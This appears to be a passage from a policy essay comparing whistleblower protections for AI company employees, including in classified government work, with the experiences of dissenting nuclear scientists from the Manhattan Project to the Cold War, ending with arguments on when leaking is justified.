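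Congress responded quickly at first to Coxon's resignation. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) relays a report that the resignation largely motivated three senators to negotiate a bipartisan safety bill. By September 29 the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Coxon's influence is difficult to separate from that of the hacking incidents. A coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) cited both "multi-agent AI incidents" and "multiple whistleblower accounts" in demanding binding safety standards. The letter did not include whistleblower protection in its minimum demands and mentioned it only among other measures that deserve attention.

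### What the companies now promise

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. The policy offers staff an anonymous hotline and recognizes their right to report to government agencies. In the same month, Anthropic revised its scaling policy, which sets out the safety measures it will take as its models improve. In the revision, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy, with a route to the board for reports about the official in charge. It also promised not to use non-disparagement terms to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly or disclosing that such terms exist.

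These policies meet much of what the Right to Warn signers asked for on criticism and anonymous reporting. But in mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found that OpenAI was the only leading developer that had published its full whistleblowing policy. Staff at the others had to rely on policies that outsiders could not read. A company can also change its policy later, as Google did with its pledge on weapons.

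### The laws that followed

| Law | People it protects | What they can report | Protected recipients | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's transparency rules | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues able to investigate | In force since January 2026 |
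| New York's Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, former employees and some contractors | Any breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | In force, expanded in 2022 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Breaches of federal law, a poor response to a substantial and specific danger, or weak security around advanced AI | Managers, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Not passed |
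| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, shareholders, former staff, job applicants and others | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | Company channels and authorities, and the public in limited cases | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 |

SB 53 requires the danger to be severe. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident of a listed type, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The safety executive's concerns about children would probably not have qualified, though California's older whistleblower law would protect her if she had reported a breach of law.

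The group of employees protected by California's SB 53 is also small. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed it. An engineer who trains models but isn't responsible for safety incidents may not be protected, even if she discovers the danger first. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds that all employees can most likely use the law's internal channel to report a violation of law, but only the smaller group can use it to report a catastrophic risk.

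Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must provide that channel and let people use it anonymously. They must update the employee monthly on what they have done about her report and give officers and directors quarterly summaries. A director the employee has accused does not receive the summary, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. In court, an employee alleging retaliation must show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

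California's attorney general also needs someone who can assess the warnings, such as a claim that a model has evaded its developer's control. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* reports that the office was hiring an AI expert. From 2027 the office must publish yearly anonymized summaries of the reports it receives, which should give the first evidence of how often employees use the law.

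New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it has no whistleblower section. AI workers there rely on the state's general labor law, which applies regardless of job title and does not require the reported risk to be catastrophic. They must usually try to notify their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger.

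The federal bill would have helped Aschenbrenner more than either state law. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers any security lapse that could let someone steal a leading AI system, and it protects reports to people inside the company with authority to act. His memo to board members would probably qualify, but the document he gave to outside researchers would not. An employee who won her case would get her job back, twice her lost pay, and damages. If the Labor Department did not decide the case within 180 days, she could ask a federal court for a jury trial. No contract could waive these rights.

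Employers would probably exploit a weakness in the bill, which protects a report of danger only if the company has failed "to appropriately respond" to the danger, or if the employee reasonably believes it has. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, argue that no comparable federal law has this condition and that a company could point to any response, however superficial. They also note that the bill would not cover researchers at outside organizations that test a developer's models, or protect public disclosure when other channels have failed.

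Senator Grassley's office announced in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had endorsed the bill, but in July 2026 it was still in the committee that received it in May 2025. Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text that June as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Neither version had become law by early December.

Congress could also weaken the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House proposal to override state AI laws temporarily. That threat has eased. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that none of the three main frontier AI bills in December would displace stronger state laws.

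EU law gives public warnings the broadest protection. It covers a worker who goes public after reporting to the authorities if they took no appropriate action in time, or if she has reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. None of the American laws in the table would have protected Coxon's posts or an employee who gave OpenAI's exit agreement to Vox.

### A company contract and a secrecy duty

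Suppose that OpenAI's former employees had held clearances and that their concerns were about a classified model.

| | Private confidentiality contract | Secrecy duty under a clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Who can waive it | The company | The government alone |
| Penalty | Dismissal, a lawsuit or lost equity; prosecution is possible for stealing trade secrets | Loss of clearance and profits, and up to ten years in prison for each offense |
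| Public pressure | Can attack both the contract and the conduct it hides | Can attack the rules, but the public can't see the conduct |
| Access to a lawyer | Any lawyer, in confidence | A lawyer with clearance and official permission for the classified details |
| Speech after leaving | Depends on the contract, which a company can drop or a court can refuse to enforce | Restricted for life |

Who has the power to waive the duty of secrecy probably matters most. In 2024 the embarrassed managers could end their embarrassment by releasing their former staff from that duty. An AI company might agree that a cleared researcher should speak but be unable to release her from her promise to the government, so customers and recruits who boycotted the company would be putting pressure on the wrong organization.

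Public pressure on the government is possible but needs evidence. The standard secrecy agreement is a public form, so nobody has to leak it as someone leaked OpenAI's documents. But critics would not have the test result, and they would have trouble finding anyone to corroborate the dissenter. Hubinger and Marks could support Coxon because they were free to describe their opinions and their company's lack of a plan. In a secret program, the state of the safety work might be classified, and a colleague who confirmed a dissenter's account could be committing a crime even if she added no detail.

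Legal advice is easier to get in a commercial dispute partly because a 2016 federal law gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity would not cover someone who reports a danger that breaks no law, and it does not apply to classified information. Lawsuits would also reveal less about classified work. Musk's lawyers could question Sutskever under oath, but in a case about a classified model, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court when disclosure would harm national security.

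After any required review, a cleared researcher could still publish an opinion like Coxon's, but not the classified result behind it.

### The new laws and classified work

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. The act puts its transparency rules in the Business and Professions Code and its whistleblower rules in the Labor Code, but this exception is among the bill's general provisions and refers to the whole act, so it seems to cover both. Even if it covered only the transparency rules, a cleared employee would gain little, because federal secrecy law overrides state law anyway.

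The word "strictly" leaves her some protection. A contract that bars unauthorized disclosure conflicts with a right to give classified results to California's attorney general, but it does not require the company to fire her for taking them to a manager with the right clearance or to a federal inspector general. SB 53 protects reports to federal authorities, so it might give an intelligence contractor's employee a route to state court that the federal contractor statute denies her. No court appears to have considered this. The company could answer that it removed her because the agency revoked her clearance, and the government could withhold the evidence she needed to prove otherwise.

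She might fail at an earlier stage because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. If the Pentagon lawfully used a model that the company's own testers considered unsafe, the company could argue that the danger came from the Pentagon's decision. She could reply that the fault arose when the company trained the model, before the government was involved.

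The federal bill has no clause on classified information. It protects only a "lawful act", so it would not protect an employee who sent classified test results to an unauthorized regulator. If she gave them to a member of Congress who was authorized to see them, she could claim protection against retaliation by her company. But the bill defines an employer as someone in commerce who pays her for her work, which would not ordinarily include the agency that grants her clearance, so the agency could revoke it without violating the bill. The bill also doesn't specify how the Labor Department would handle classified evidence, although its investigators would need to see some to decide whether her belief was reasonable.

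The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether the developer is public or private, so a fault in such a system can't be a breach of the Act. The EU's Whistleblower Directive also leaves national rules on classified information in force, so a worker who revealed a secret while reporting a real breach could still face punishment under her own country's law.

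The word "exclusively" matters for general models because a company may sell the same model to hospitals and to a defense ministry, and the civilian version remains under the AI Act. A worker in Europe who found a fault in that version could report it, as could a worker in California if the fault met the threshold for catastrophic risk, provided that neither revealed anything about the military use. A cleared researcher who found the fault only in the secret version would have to hope that an uncleared colleague found it independently, because telling the colleague where to look could itself be an unauthorized disclosure.

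## What did dissenting nuclear scientists achieve under secrecy?

No AI researcher is publicly known to have fought a dispute like Coxon's from inside a classified program, but nuclear scientists have done so several times since 1944. The first of them worked on the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb during World War II. No whistleblower laws protected them, and the Espionage Act already applied to them. The project's official history records over 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorized people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. Most seem to have been accidental, and security officers usually reprimanded the employee and warned him about the Act.

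James Franck, a refugee from Germany and a Nobel laureate, worked at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory. According to the science writer Garisto, he wrote in April 1945 that the secrecy rules would become intolerable if they brought scientists' "conscience as citizens and human beings" into conflict with their oath.

### Rotblat's silent departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico with the British team in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Late that year he learned that the Germans had abandoned their project, and he asked to go home.

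According to *Rotblat Account*, the intelligence chief had a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe on private business, but he could disprove the rest, and the chief conceded that the file was worthless. The chief still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving, and they agreed he would say he was worried about his wife, who was in Poland. The New York Review of Books reports that security officials threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues the real reason. A box containing his research notes and letters disappeared on the way to New York. The spying accusation also kept him out of the United States until 1964, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

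When Joseph Rotblat left, the Manhattan Project lost one physicist, and his colleagues learned nothing from his departure. He did not publish his reasons until 1985. By then he had spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons, work for which he later shared the Nobel Peace Prize.

Rotblat's motives for leaving may also have been more mixed than in the familiar story. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, relays the view of Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the head of the British team had diplomatic reasons to remove non-British members and partly pushed Rotblat out. Rotblat could not correct the record at the time because he had agreed to give a false explanation.

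### The Franck Report

By the spring of 1945 the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had finished most of its work for the bomb, and some of its scientists began to consider what would follow. On June 2 their director, Arthur Compton, briefed them on the Interim Committee, a group advising Secretary of War Henry Stimson on nuclear policy. The briefing prompted a rush of activity, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. A committee of seven, chaired by James Franck and including the physicist Leo Szilard, completed a secret memorandum on June 11.

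Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, argued that the United States could not stay ahead in nuclear weapons for long. Foreign scientists knew the basic physics, and the Soviet Union was so large that it must have uranium. Other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw even. Having more bombs would not make American cities safe, because a weaker enemy would be tempted to strike first. The committee thought the country could protect itself only by scattering its industry and population or by reaching an international agreement with real controls, which would require trust.

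The committee therefore thought that the way the United States revealed the bomb might be fateful. If the United States destroyed a Japanese city without warning, other countries would find it hard to believe that it wanted such weapons abolished. Franck and his colleagues proposed demonstrating the bomb first, in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations, as the wartime allies called themselves. The United States could still use it against Japan afterwards if the allies and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

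The committee also argued that readers who considered international control hopeless had even more reason to wait, because revealing the bomb would start an arms race before the United States had built a large stockpile. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. This was close to the committee's estimate, although Soviet spies in the project had helped.

Compton sent the memorandum to Stimson's office on June 12. In his cover letter he objected that delay would make the war "longer and more expensive of human lives" (Kirstein, 2001, *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*). Stimson consulted a scientific panel of four project leaders: Compton, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. On June 16 they answered that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war".

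Von Hippel and Yoshida (2016) point out in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* that the panel had changed the question. Franck's committee wanted to show the bomb to the allies to make arms control possible, while the panel considered whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender. The panel had a case on that narrower question, because a night explosion over Tokyo Bay would have faded to a tenth of its peak brightness in about eight seconds, and few officials would have seen it. A bomb dropped on a forest near Tokyo would have left lasting evidence, and von Hippel and Yoshida think it might have affected Japan's leaders as much as the bombing of two distant cities did. But they doubt that restraint would have prevented an arms race with Stalin.

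### Szilard's petition and its rivals

Szilard had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction and helped persuade President Roosevelt to start the project. He now wanted scientists to make the moral case to President Truman directly. In the July 3 draft of *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, he first asked that the United States not use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". Fifty-nine people in Chicago signed it.

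In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard admitted that the petition had little chance of changing events, but he wanted the signers "clearly and unmistakably on record". He noted that many Americans blamed individual Germans for not protesting under the Nazis, even though those who protested could have risked their lives. He wrote that he and his colleagues could object "without incurring any such risks".

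On July 4, 1945, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wrote to Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's science adviser, to ask what Szilard had told him at a meeting in 1943. Dannen's *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* explains that Groves could have accused Szilard of violating the Espionage Act if Szilard had mentioned secret information. Cherwell replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness".

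Szilard rewrote the petition to gain more support. In the final version of July 17, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), he and 69 others asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. The signers ranged from Eugene Wigner, a leading physicist, to junior chemists and a technician.

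Kirstein argues convincingly from the text that the petition set conditions for using the bomb and stayed close to government policy, although historians and journalists have often described it as a plea never to bomb Japan. On July 26 the Allies publicly demanded Japan's surrender in the Potsdam Declaration, and the Japanese government dismissed the demand. Truman had therefore arguably met the petition's first condition before Hiroshima, without having read it. The signers could have answered that the terms were not detailed, since the declaration did not mention the emperor's future.

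Some other staff went further than Szilard, and some took the opposite position. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Gest counts 18 signatures on one petition from the laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and 67, including his own, on another that called for a demonstration of the bomb. According to an account he cites, the Army stopped people from circulating Szilard's petition at Oak Ridge because it hinted that the bomb was almost ready. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer dissuaded the physicist Edward Teller from circulating it.

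Two Oak Ridge scientists, George Parker and D. S. Ballantine, wrote a "counterpetition" in favor of using the bomb. They claimed to speak above all for people with sons and daughters at the front, and they accused Szilard of exposing the project's secrets. They had a point about secrecy, because everyone who reads a petition inside a compartmented program learns something about the program. That makes collective dissent much harder to organize there than a letter among Google employees.

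### The Chicago poll

Compton also had the Chicago scientists polled. Section chiefs showed the questions to people individually, and each voter put a number in an envelope (Daniels, 1945, *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*). About two-thirds of the academic staff in the polled sections took part.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in the most effective military way to bring prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
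| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| 4. Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the bomb as secret as possible and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

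Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, added the first two options together and later wrote that 61 percent had favored using the bomb in a military setting. In 1960 *U.S. News and World Report* added the second and third and found that 72 percent had wanted a demonstration and another chance for Japan to surrender. Both totals include the 69 people who chose the second option.

The dispute depends on what those 69 people understood by a "military demonstration in Japan". They may have imagined an explosion over an empty area or an attack on a naval base. Kirstein notes that officials often used the phrase as a euphemism for bombing that included civilian targets, so a defender of the government could even say that Hiroshima was the demonstration. The poll doesn't show which meaning they had in mind, but 127 of the 150 voters rejected the first option, which put military effectiveness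 ahead of any new chance to surrender. In his letter to Groves, Nichols gave the figures for only the first two options and described the scientists as generally supporting the existing plans.

### How the petition missed the president

Szilard's colleagues pressed him to use official channels. On July 19 he gave the petition to Compton, with the signed copy in a sealed envelope for the president. Compton sent his comments to Nichols on July 24. Nichols forwarded the papers to Groves on July 25, the same day the War Department ordered the Army Air Forces to drop the first bomb as soon after about August 3 as the weather allowed. Groves kept the petition until August 1 and then sent it to Stimson's office, where an assistant filed it. Truman, who was still in Europe for the Potsdam conference, never saw it.

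In May 1946, Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, explained why his office had decided that "no useful purpose would be served" by sending the petition to the White House. In the explanation, which Gest reproduces, he wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question and that the scientists had been able to express their views through the scientific panel. But the panel consisted of four senior men who had rejected a demonstration a month before the petition, and one of them, Compton, was also the first official to handle the petition.

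The petition spent 13 days moving between officials who favored using the bomb or had to carry out the plan. They didn't have to forbid it, because each could pass it on slowly. The 1998 whistleblower act now sets deadlines for most of the equivalent steps, but not for the security guidance that delayed the complaint against Tulsi Gabbard.

After Hiroshima, Szilard tried to publish the petition. The Army told him to have it reclassified as Secret, although he said it contained nothing secret. When he asked for a reason in writing, he received a three-page letter stamped Secret. The officer who wrote the letter supposed Groves did not want readers to conclude there had been dissension in the project. The government did not declassify the petition until 1958.

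Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, asked for its release in January 1946 and published it that May, after Army censors had altered it. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, found that the censors had removed purely political passages. They had also inked out a sentence warning that unannounced use of the bomb "might cause other nations to regard us as a nascent Germany". Wellerstein deciphered the sentence from an original copy in 2014 and remains unsure only of the word "nascent".

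Officials later listed the petition's signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and noted when many of them had left the project. Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. Kirstein found no evidence of a purge.

### Winning in the open, 1945 and 1946

The bombing of Hiroshima gave the scientists an audience and made part of their knowledge public. On August 12 the Army published the Smyth Report, a technical history of the project, which gave them a rough guide to what they could discuss.

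In October 1945 the administration backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have put atomic energy under a commission of soldiers and civilians and imposed up to ten years in prison for breaches of secrecy. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence considered it acceptable, but many scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge objected to military control and feared that the secrecy rules would cripple ordinary physics. TIME's *The Guilty Men* reported that some talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown.

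Nuclear scientists could make their case against the May-Johnson bill without disclosing classified information. Garisto describes how scientists at the Manhattan Project's four main sites coordinated by telegram and telephone, then sent representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week. Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November 1945. In December, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put a civilian commission in charge of atomic energy. Truman signed the amended version, the Atomic Energy Act, on August 1, 1946.

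The scientists had several advantages that Szilard had lacked in July 1945. Lawmakers had not yet voted, and they needed help understanding the subject. The scientists could also go back to their universities, so the government had to worry about losing them. However, others also opposed military control, and it is impossible to know whether the bill would have failed without the scientists.

The law that passed was harsher on secrecy than the bill the scientists had defeated. In early 1946 the exposure of a Soviet spy ring in Canada alarmed Congress, which added what The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* calls "heavy-handed punishments" for spreading nuclear secrets. The Act created the "born secret" category of Restricted Data and allowed the death penalty for passing on such data with intent to harm the United States. International control, the main aim of the Franck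 Report, also failed when American and Soviet negotiators could not agree at the United Nations.

### The hydrogen bomb and Oppenheimer's clearance

In October 1949, after the first Soviet test, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee of outside scientists about a proposed hydrogen bomb, the "Super". The commission later told Truman that such a weapon could obliterate 100 square miles or more, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*.

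All eight members of the General Advisory Committee who attended the meeting, including its chairman, Oppenheimer, opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Six wanted the United States never to build it because the danger to mankind would "wholly outweigh any military advantage", as quoted in Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon evil and wanted Truman to invite other countries to renounce it too. The committee also asked the government to declassify enough about the bomb to explain its policy publicly.

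Few Americans knew that the government was considering a hydrogen bomb until a senator mentioned the weapon on television in November 1949. Truman ordered the work to continue on January 31, 1950. That spring the physicist Hans Bethe, who had opposed the program, wrote an article about the bomb for *Scientific American*. Bethe believed that everything in it was already public, but the Atomic Energy Commission objected to some of the technical passages. The magazine cut them, and 3,000 printed copies were burned. An AI researcher with a security clearance could face similar objections for repeating a published finding.

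The physicist Herbert York, who had directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, reviewed the committee's report after it was declassified in the 1970s and judged its advice basically correct in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had worked on his own country's hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. If he was right, the committee had little chance of limiting the weapon by example, although waiting might still have done the United States little harm.

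Officials had asked Oppenheimer for his opinion on the hydrogen bomb, but they later used it against him. In December 1953 Nichols, who had forwarded Szilard's petition and was now the commission's general manager, sent Oppenheimer a list of charges. Most concerned his past links with communists, but one was that he had opposed the bomb. After a closed hearing in the spring of 1954, a board found him loyal but voted 2 to 1 against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed, 4 to 1, a day before the clearance would have expired anyway.

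In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission's majority said that it did not hold Oppenheimer's views on the hydrogen bomb against him and relied instead on "fundamental defects" in his character. Oppenheimer died in 1967. In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision, saying in *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) that the process had violated the commission's own regulations. According to The Columbian, her order found that the commission's leaders had wanted to "discredit Oppenheimer in public debates over nuclear weapons policy".

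In 1945 Groves looked for a crime Szilard might have committed. By 1954 officials did not need a crime, because they could end a critic's influence by revoking his clearance. Oppenheimer kept his post at a private institute in Princeton but could no longer see the secrets he needed to advise the government.

### Woodruff and the X-ray laser

The case most like a dispute over AI test results began at Livermore in 1983. Roy Woodruff ran the laboratory's weapons program, which was developing a laser that would channel a nuclear explosion's energy into X-ray beams. Teller, who had helped found the laboratory, promoted the laser as part of the defense against Soviet missiles that President Ronald Reagan hoped to build.

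In December 1983 Teller wrote to Reagan's science adviser that the X-ray laser was entering its engineering phase. Woodruff considered this false because researchers had not yet established that a weapon was possible. He drafted a correction, but the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, would not let him send it. A year later Teller made larger claims to senior officials, including the arms negotiator Paul Nitze, and Batzel blocked Woodruff's second letter. The claims and the evidence against them were classified, so independent physicists could not easily judge who was right.

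Woodruff resigned from his management post in October 1985. He stayed at Livermore in a lesser job, with a small office that colleagues called "Gorky West", after the city where the Soviet government had exiled Sakharov. He filed a grievance with the University of California, which ran the laboratory, and the dispute reached the press in 1987. The university upheld his complaint about his treatment, and he returned to a senior position.

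The General Accounting Office, as the GAO was then called, gave him less support. In 1988 it confirmed that Batzel had held back the letters, but it also found that others at the laboratory had described the program just as optimistically and that Woodruff had had other chances to inform officials. These findings may be fair, but if a whole laboratory is optimistic about its main project, comparing its statements with one another won't show whether the optimism is justified. The government ended work on the X-ray laser in the early 1990s without building a weapon.

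Woodruff had clearance, expertise and authority over the project, but still could not get a letter to the officials who were relying on Teller. The hypothetical AI researcher has less authority, but she does have a statutory right to go to an inspector general. However, a disagreement about how soon a technology will work might not count as a protected disclosure.

### Doyle's article

In early 2013 James Doyle, a political scientist at Los Alamos, published an article in the journal *Survival* arguing that the United States should work toward eliminating nuclear weapons. The article did not reveal a fault in any system, and the laboratory's reviewers had cleared it as unclassified. Doyle had written it in his own time.

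Soon after Doyle's article appeared, a congressional aide asked whether it contained secrets, and Los Alamos then decided that it did. Officials examined Doyle's home computer, docked his pay and withdrew his access to classified work. In July 2014, after 17 years at the laboratory, he lost his job. The laboratory cited budget cuts, but Doyle believed it was punishing him for his views. The article was still available online, and the government could not identify the supposedly secret passage without drawing attention to it, so outsiders could not check the claim that the article contained secrets.

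The case should worry any cleared researcher who plans to publish an argument about AI policy. Doyle had followed the review procedure, but its approval did not protect him when other officials changed their minds. He would also have struggled to claim whistleblower protection for the article itself, because an argument for abolishing a weapon looks much more like a policy disagreement than a report of a specific danger.

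### Sakharov

Like the Americans, Sakharov began by objecting privately. He warned Soviet leaders about radioactive fallout and in 1961 urged Nikita Khrushchev not to resume nuclear tests. Khrushchev told him to leave politics to the politicians. Sakharov had more success when he encouraged officials to accept the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, though both governments already had reasons to want it.

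In 1967 Andrei Sakharov wrote secretly to the Soviet leadership in favor of limiting missile defenses, and officials refused to let him publish his argument. The next year he circulated an essay on nuclear war and intellectual freedom that newspapers abroad printed. It gave away no weapons secrets, but the government removed him from secret work. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975, but the government refused to let him travel to collect it, saying that he knew state secrets. In 1980, after he criticized the invasion of Afghanistan, the government exiled him to Gorky for nearly seven years. The American scientists who dissented faced nothing comparable, and they also had a legislature and newspapers that could take up their cause.

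### What separated the cases

| Case | Channel | Timing | Result | Personal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotblat, 1944 | Resignation, with his reasons kept secret | Before the first test | None on the project | Spying accusation, years of exclusion from the United States |
| Franck Report, 1945 | Memorandum through the laboratory director | Eight weeks before Hiroshima | The panel rejected a demonstration | Little known |
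| Szilard's petition, 1945 | Petition through the chain of command | Under three weeks before Hiroshima | Never reached Truman | Surveillance; retaliation disputed |
| Scientists' movement, 1945–46 | Press and Congress | Before lawmakers voted | Civilian control, with harsher secrecy | Little known |
| Oppenheimer's committee, 1949 | Official advice | Before Truman's decision | Truman overruled it | Oppenheimer lost his clearance in 1954 |
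| Woodruff, 1983–85 | Letters that his director blocked | During development | No correction sent; grievance upheld | Two years in a lesser post |
| Doyle, 2013 | Reviewed public article | No decision pending | No known change in policy | Lost access and job |
| Sakharov, 1961–68 | Private appeals, then an essay abroad | Before and after decisions | Some influence on the 1963 treaty | Lost secret work; later exile |

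Speaking early was not enough for Oppenheimer's committee, which gave its advice at the government's request before the decision and was still overruled. The scientists' movement clearly affected a decision. Its members could argue in public before elected officials voted, and they were asking for a law about who should control the technology, whereas Franck and Szilard were asking a wartime government to hold back a weapon on which it had spent about $2 billion.

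This comparison leaves out internal dissent that stayed secret, which may be where most successes are. One partial success became known. Robert Peurifoy, an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, argued from the 1970s that some older bombs might detonate in a fire or plane crash. He worked through memos and briefings for more than 15 years, while the military resisted paying for changes. In 1990 an expert panel reporting to Congress endorsed many of his concerns, and the government withdrew or refitted some of the weapons. He got these changes without a leak, but an accident could have happened during the delay.

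### How far the comparison with AI holds

Nuclear knowledge, like AI, began outside government. Physicists published the discovery of fission in 1939. But during the war the government employed most of the leading American specialists, and only a state could build the plants that produced the bomb's fuel. By contrast, AI companies own the most capable models and the computers that run them, and they also sell to the public. Physicists who left Los Alamos could not study a bomb elsewhere, but an AI researcher without a clearance can study a commercial model and may find and publish a fault that the classified version shares.

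AI dissenters can also discuss the general danger openly, as Coxon did, whereas Franck's committee could not tell the public that an atomic bomb was possible. This advantage shrinks if the fault appears only in a version built for the government, or if rules like those the NSA reportedly drafted for cryptography require clearances for private research.

An AI researcher can move to a rival company within weeks, which gives her some of the leverage physicists had in late 1945. But the rival may also supply the Pentagon's classified networks. She would still be bound by her promise of secrecy, so she could not tell her new colleagues about a fault they might be about to repeat.

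AI researchers differ more from Franck and Szilard in the kind of harm they warn about. Franck and Szilard expected the bomb to work and feared what governments would do with it, so officials could answer that war and diplomacy were not the physicists' field. A researcher who finds that a model exceeds its operators' limits is reporting that the product does not do what the government bought it for. She is closer to Woodruff or Peurifoy, and her technical knowledge bears directly on the question. Military officials also have their own interest in listening to her, because they do not want a weapon that acts against their orders.

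A dissenting AI researcher may find it harder to prove her case than the nuclear scientists did. In 1942 Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated how much energy such a reaction would produce and lose, and concluded that it could not sustain itself. They could settle the matter inside the secret program because they agreed on the physics. AI researchers have no comparable theory for calculating whether a model will escape control, so her managers can in good faith reach a different conclusion from the same tests.

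The scientists of 1945 got a public hearing only after the government had used the atomic bomb and announced it. An agency could run a faulty AI model for years without telling anyone outside. If the fault eventually caused a loss of control too serious to hide, the public would learn of the danger too late for a researcher's warning to prevent that loss of control.

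## Can leaking a classified warning about AI be justified?

If an agency kept a faulty AI model in service and the official watchdogs did nothing, an insider could tell the press. American law has no public-interest defense for such a leak, but an illegal disclosure can be morally right. Political theorists and lawyers have argued about when it is, especially since Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013. They mainly discuss wars and surveillance programs, so we have to extrapolate somewhat to apply their conditions for justified leaking to a faulty AI model.

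### Who authorized the leaker?

Rahul Sagar accepts that Congress and the courts may miss abuses, because they depend on the executive branch for classified information and the expertise to interpret it. He therefore does not think officials must keep every secret. His main worry is that leakers lack authority. Sagar (2015), in *Against Moral Absolutism*, points out that a leaker acts for fellow citizens "who have not authorized him to do so". Unlike the government that keeps the secret, the employee was not chosen by voters. She volunteered for the work, as a conscript does not, and can resign if it offends her conscience. If she misjudges the danger, her mistake may harm other people.

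Sagar also argues that a leak can take a choice away from the public. Citizens might have wanted their government to eavesdrop on German leaders, but once Snowden's files exposed the practice, the Germans could take precautions. Similarly, voters might accept a military model with a weakness as long as enemies did not know about it, but a leak would remove that option.

Sagar warns that reporters don't always know the wider context, and an employee inside a compartment may not know it either. She may have seen the model exceed its limits without knowing that engineers elsewhere have built an independent way to shut it down.

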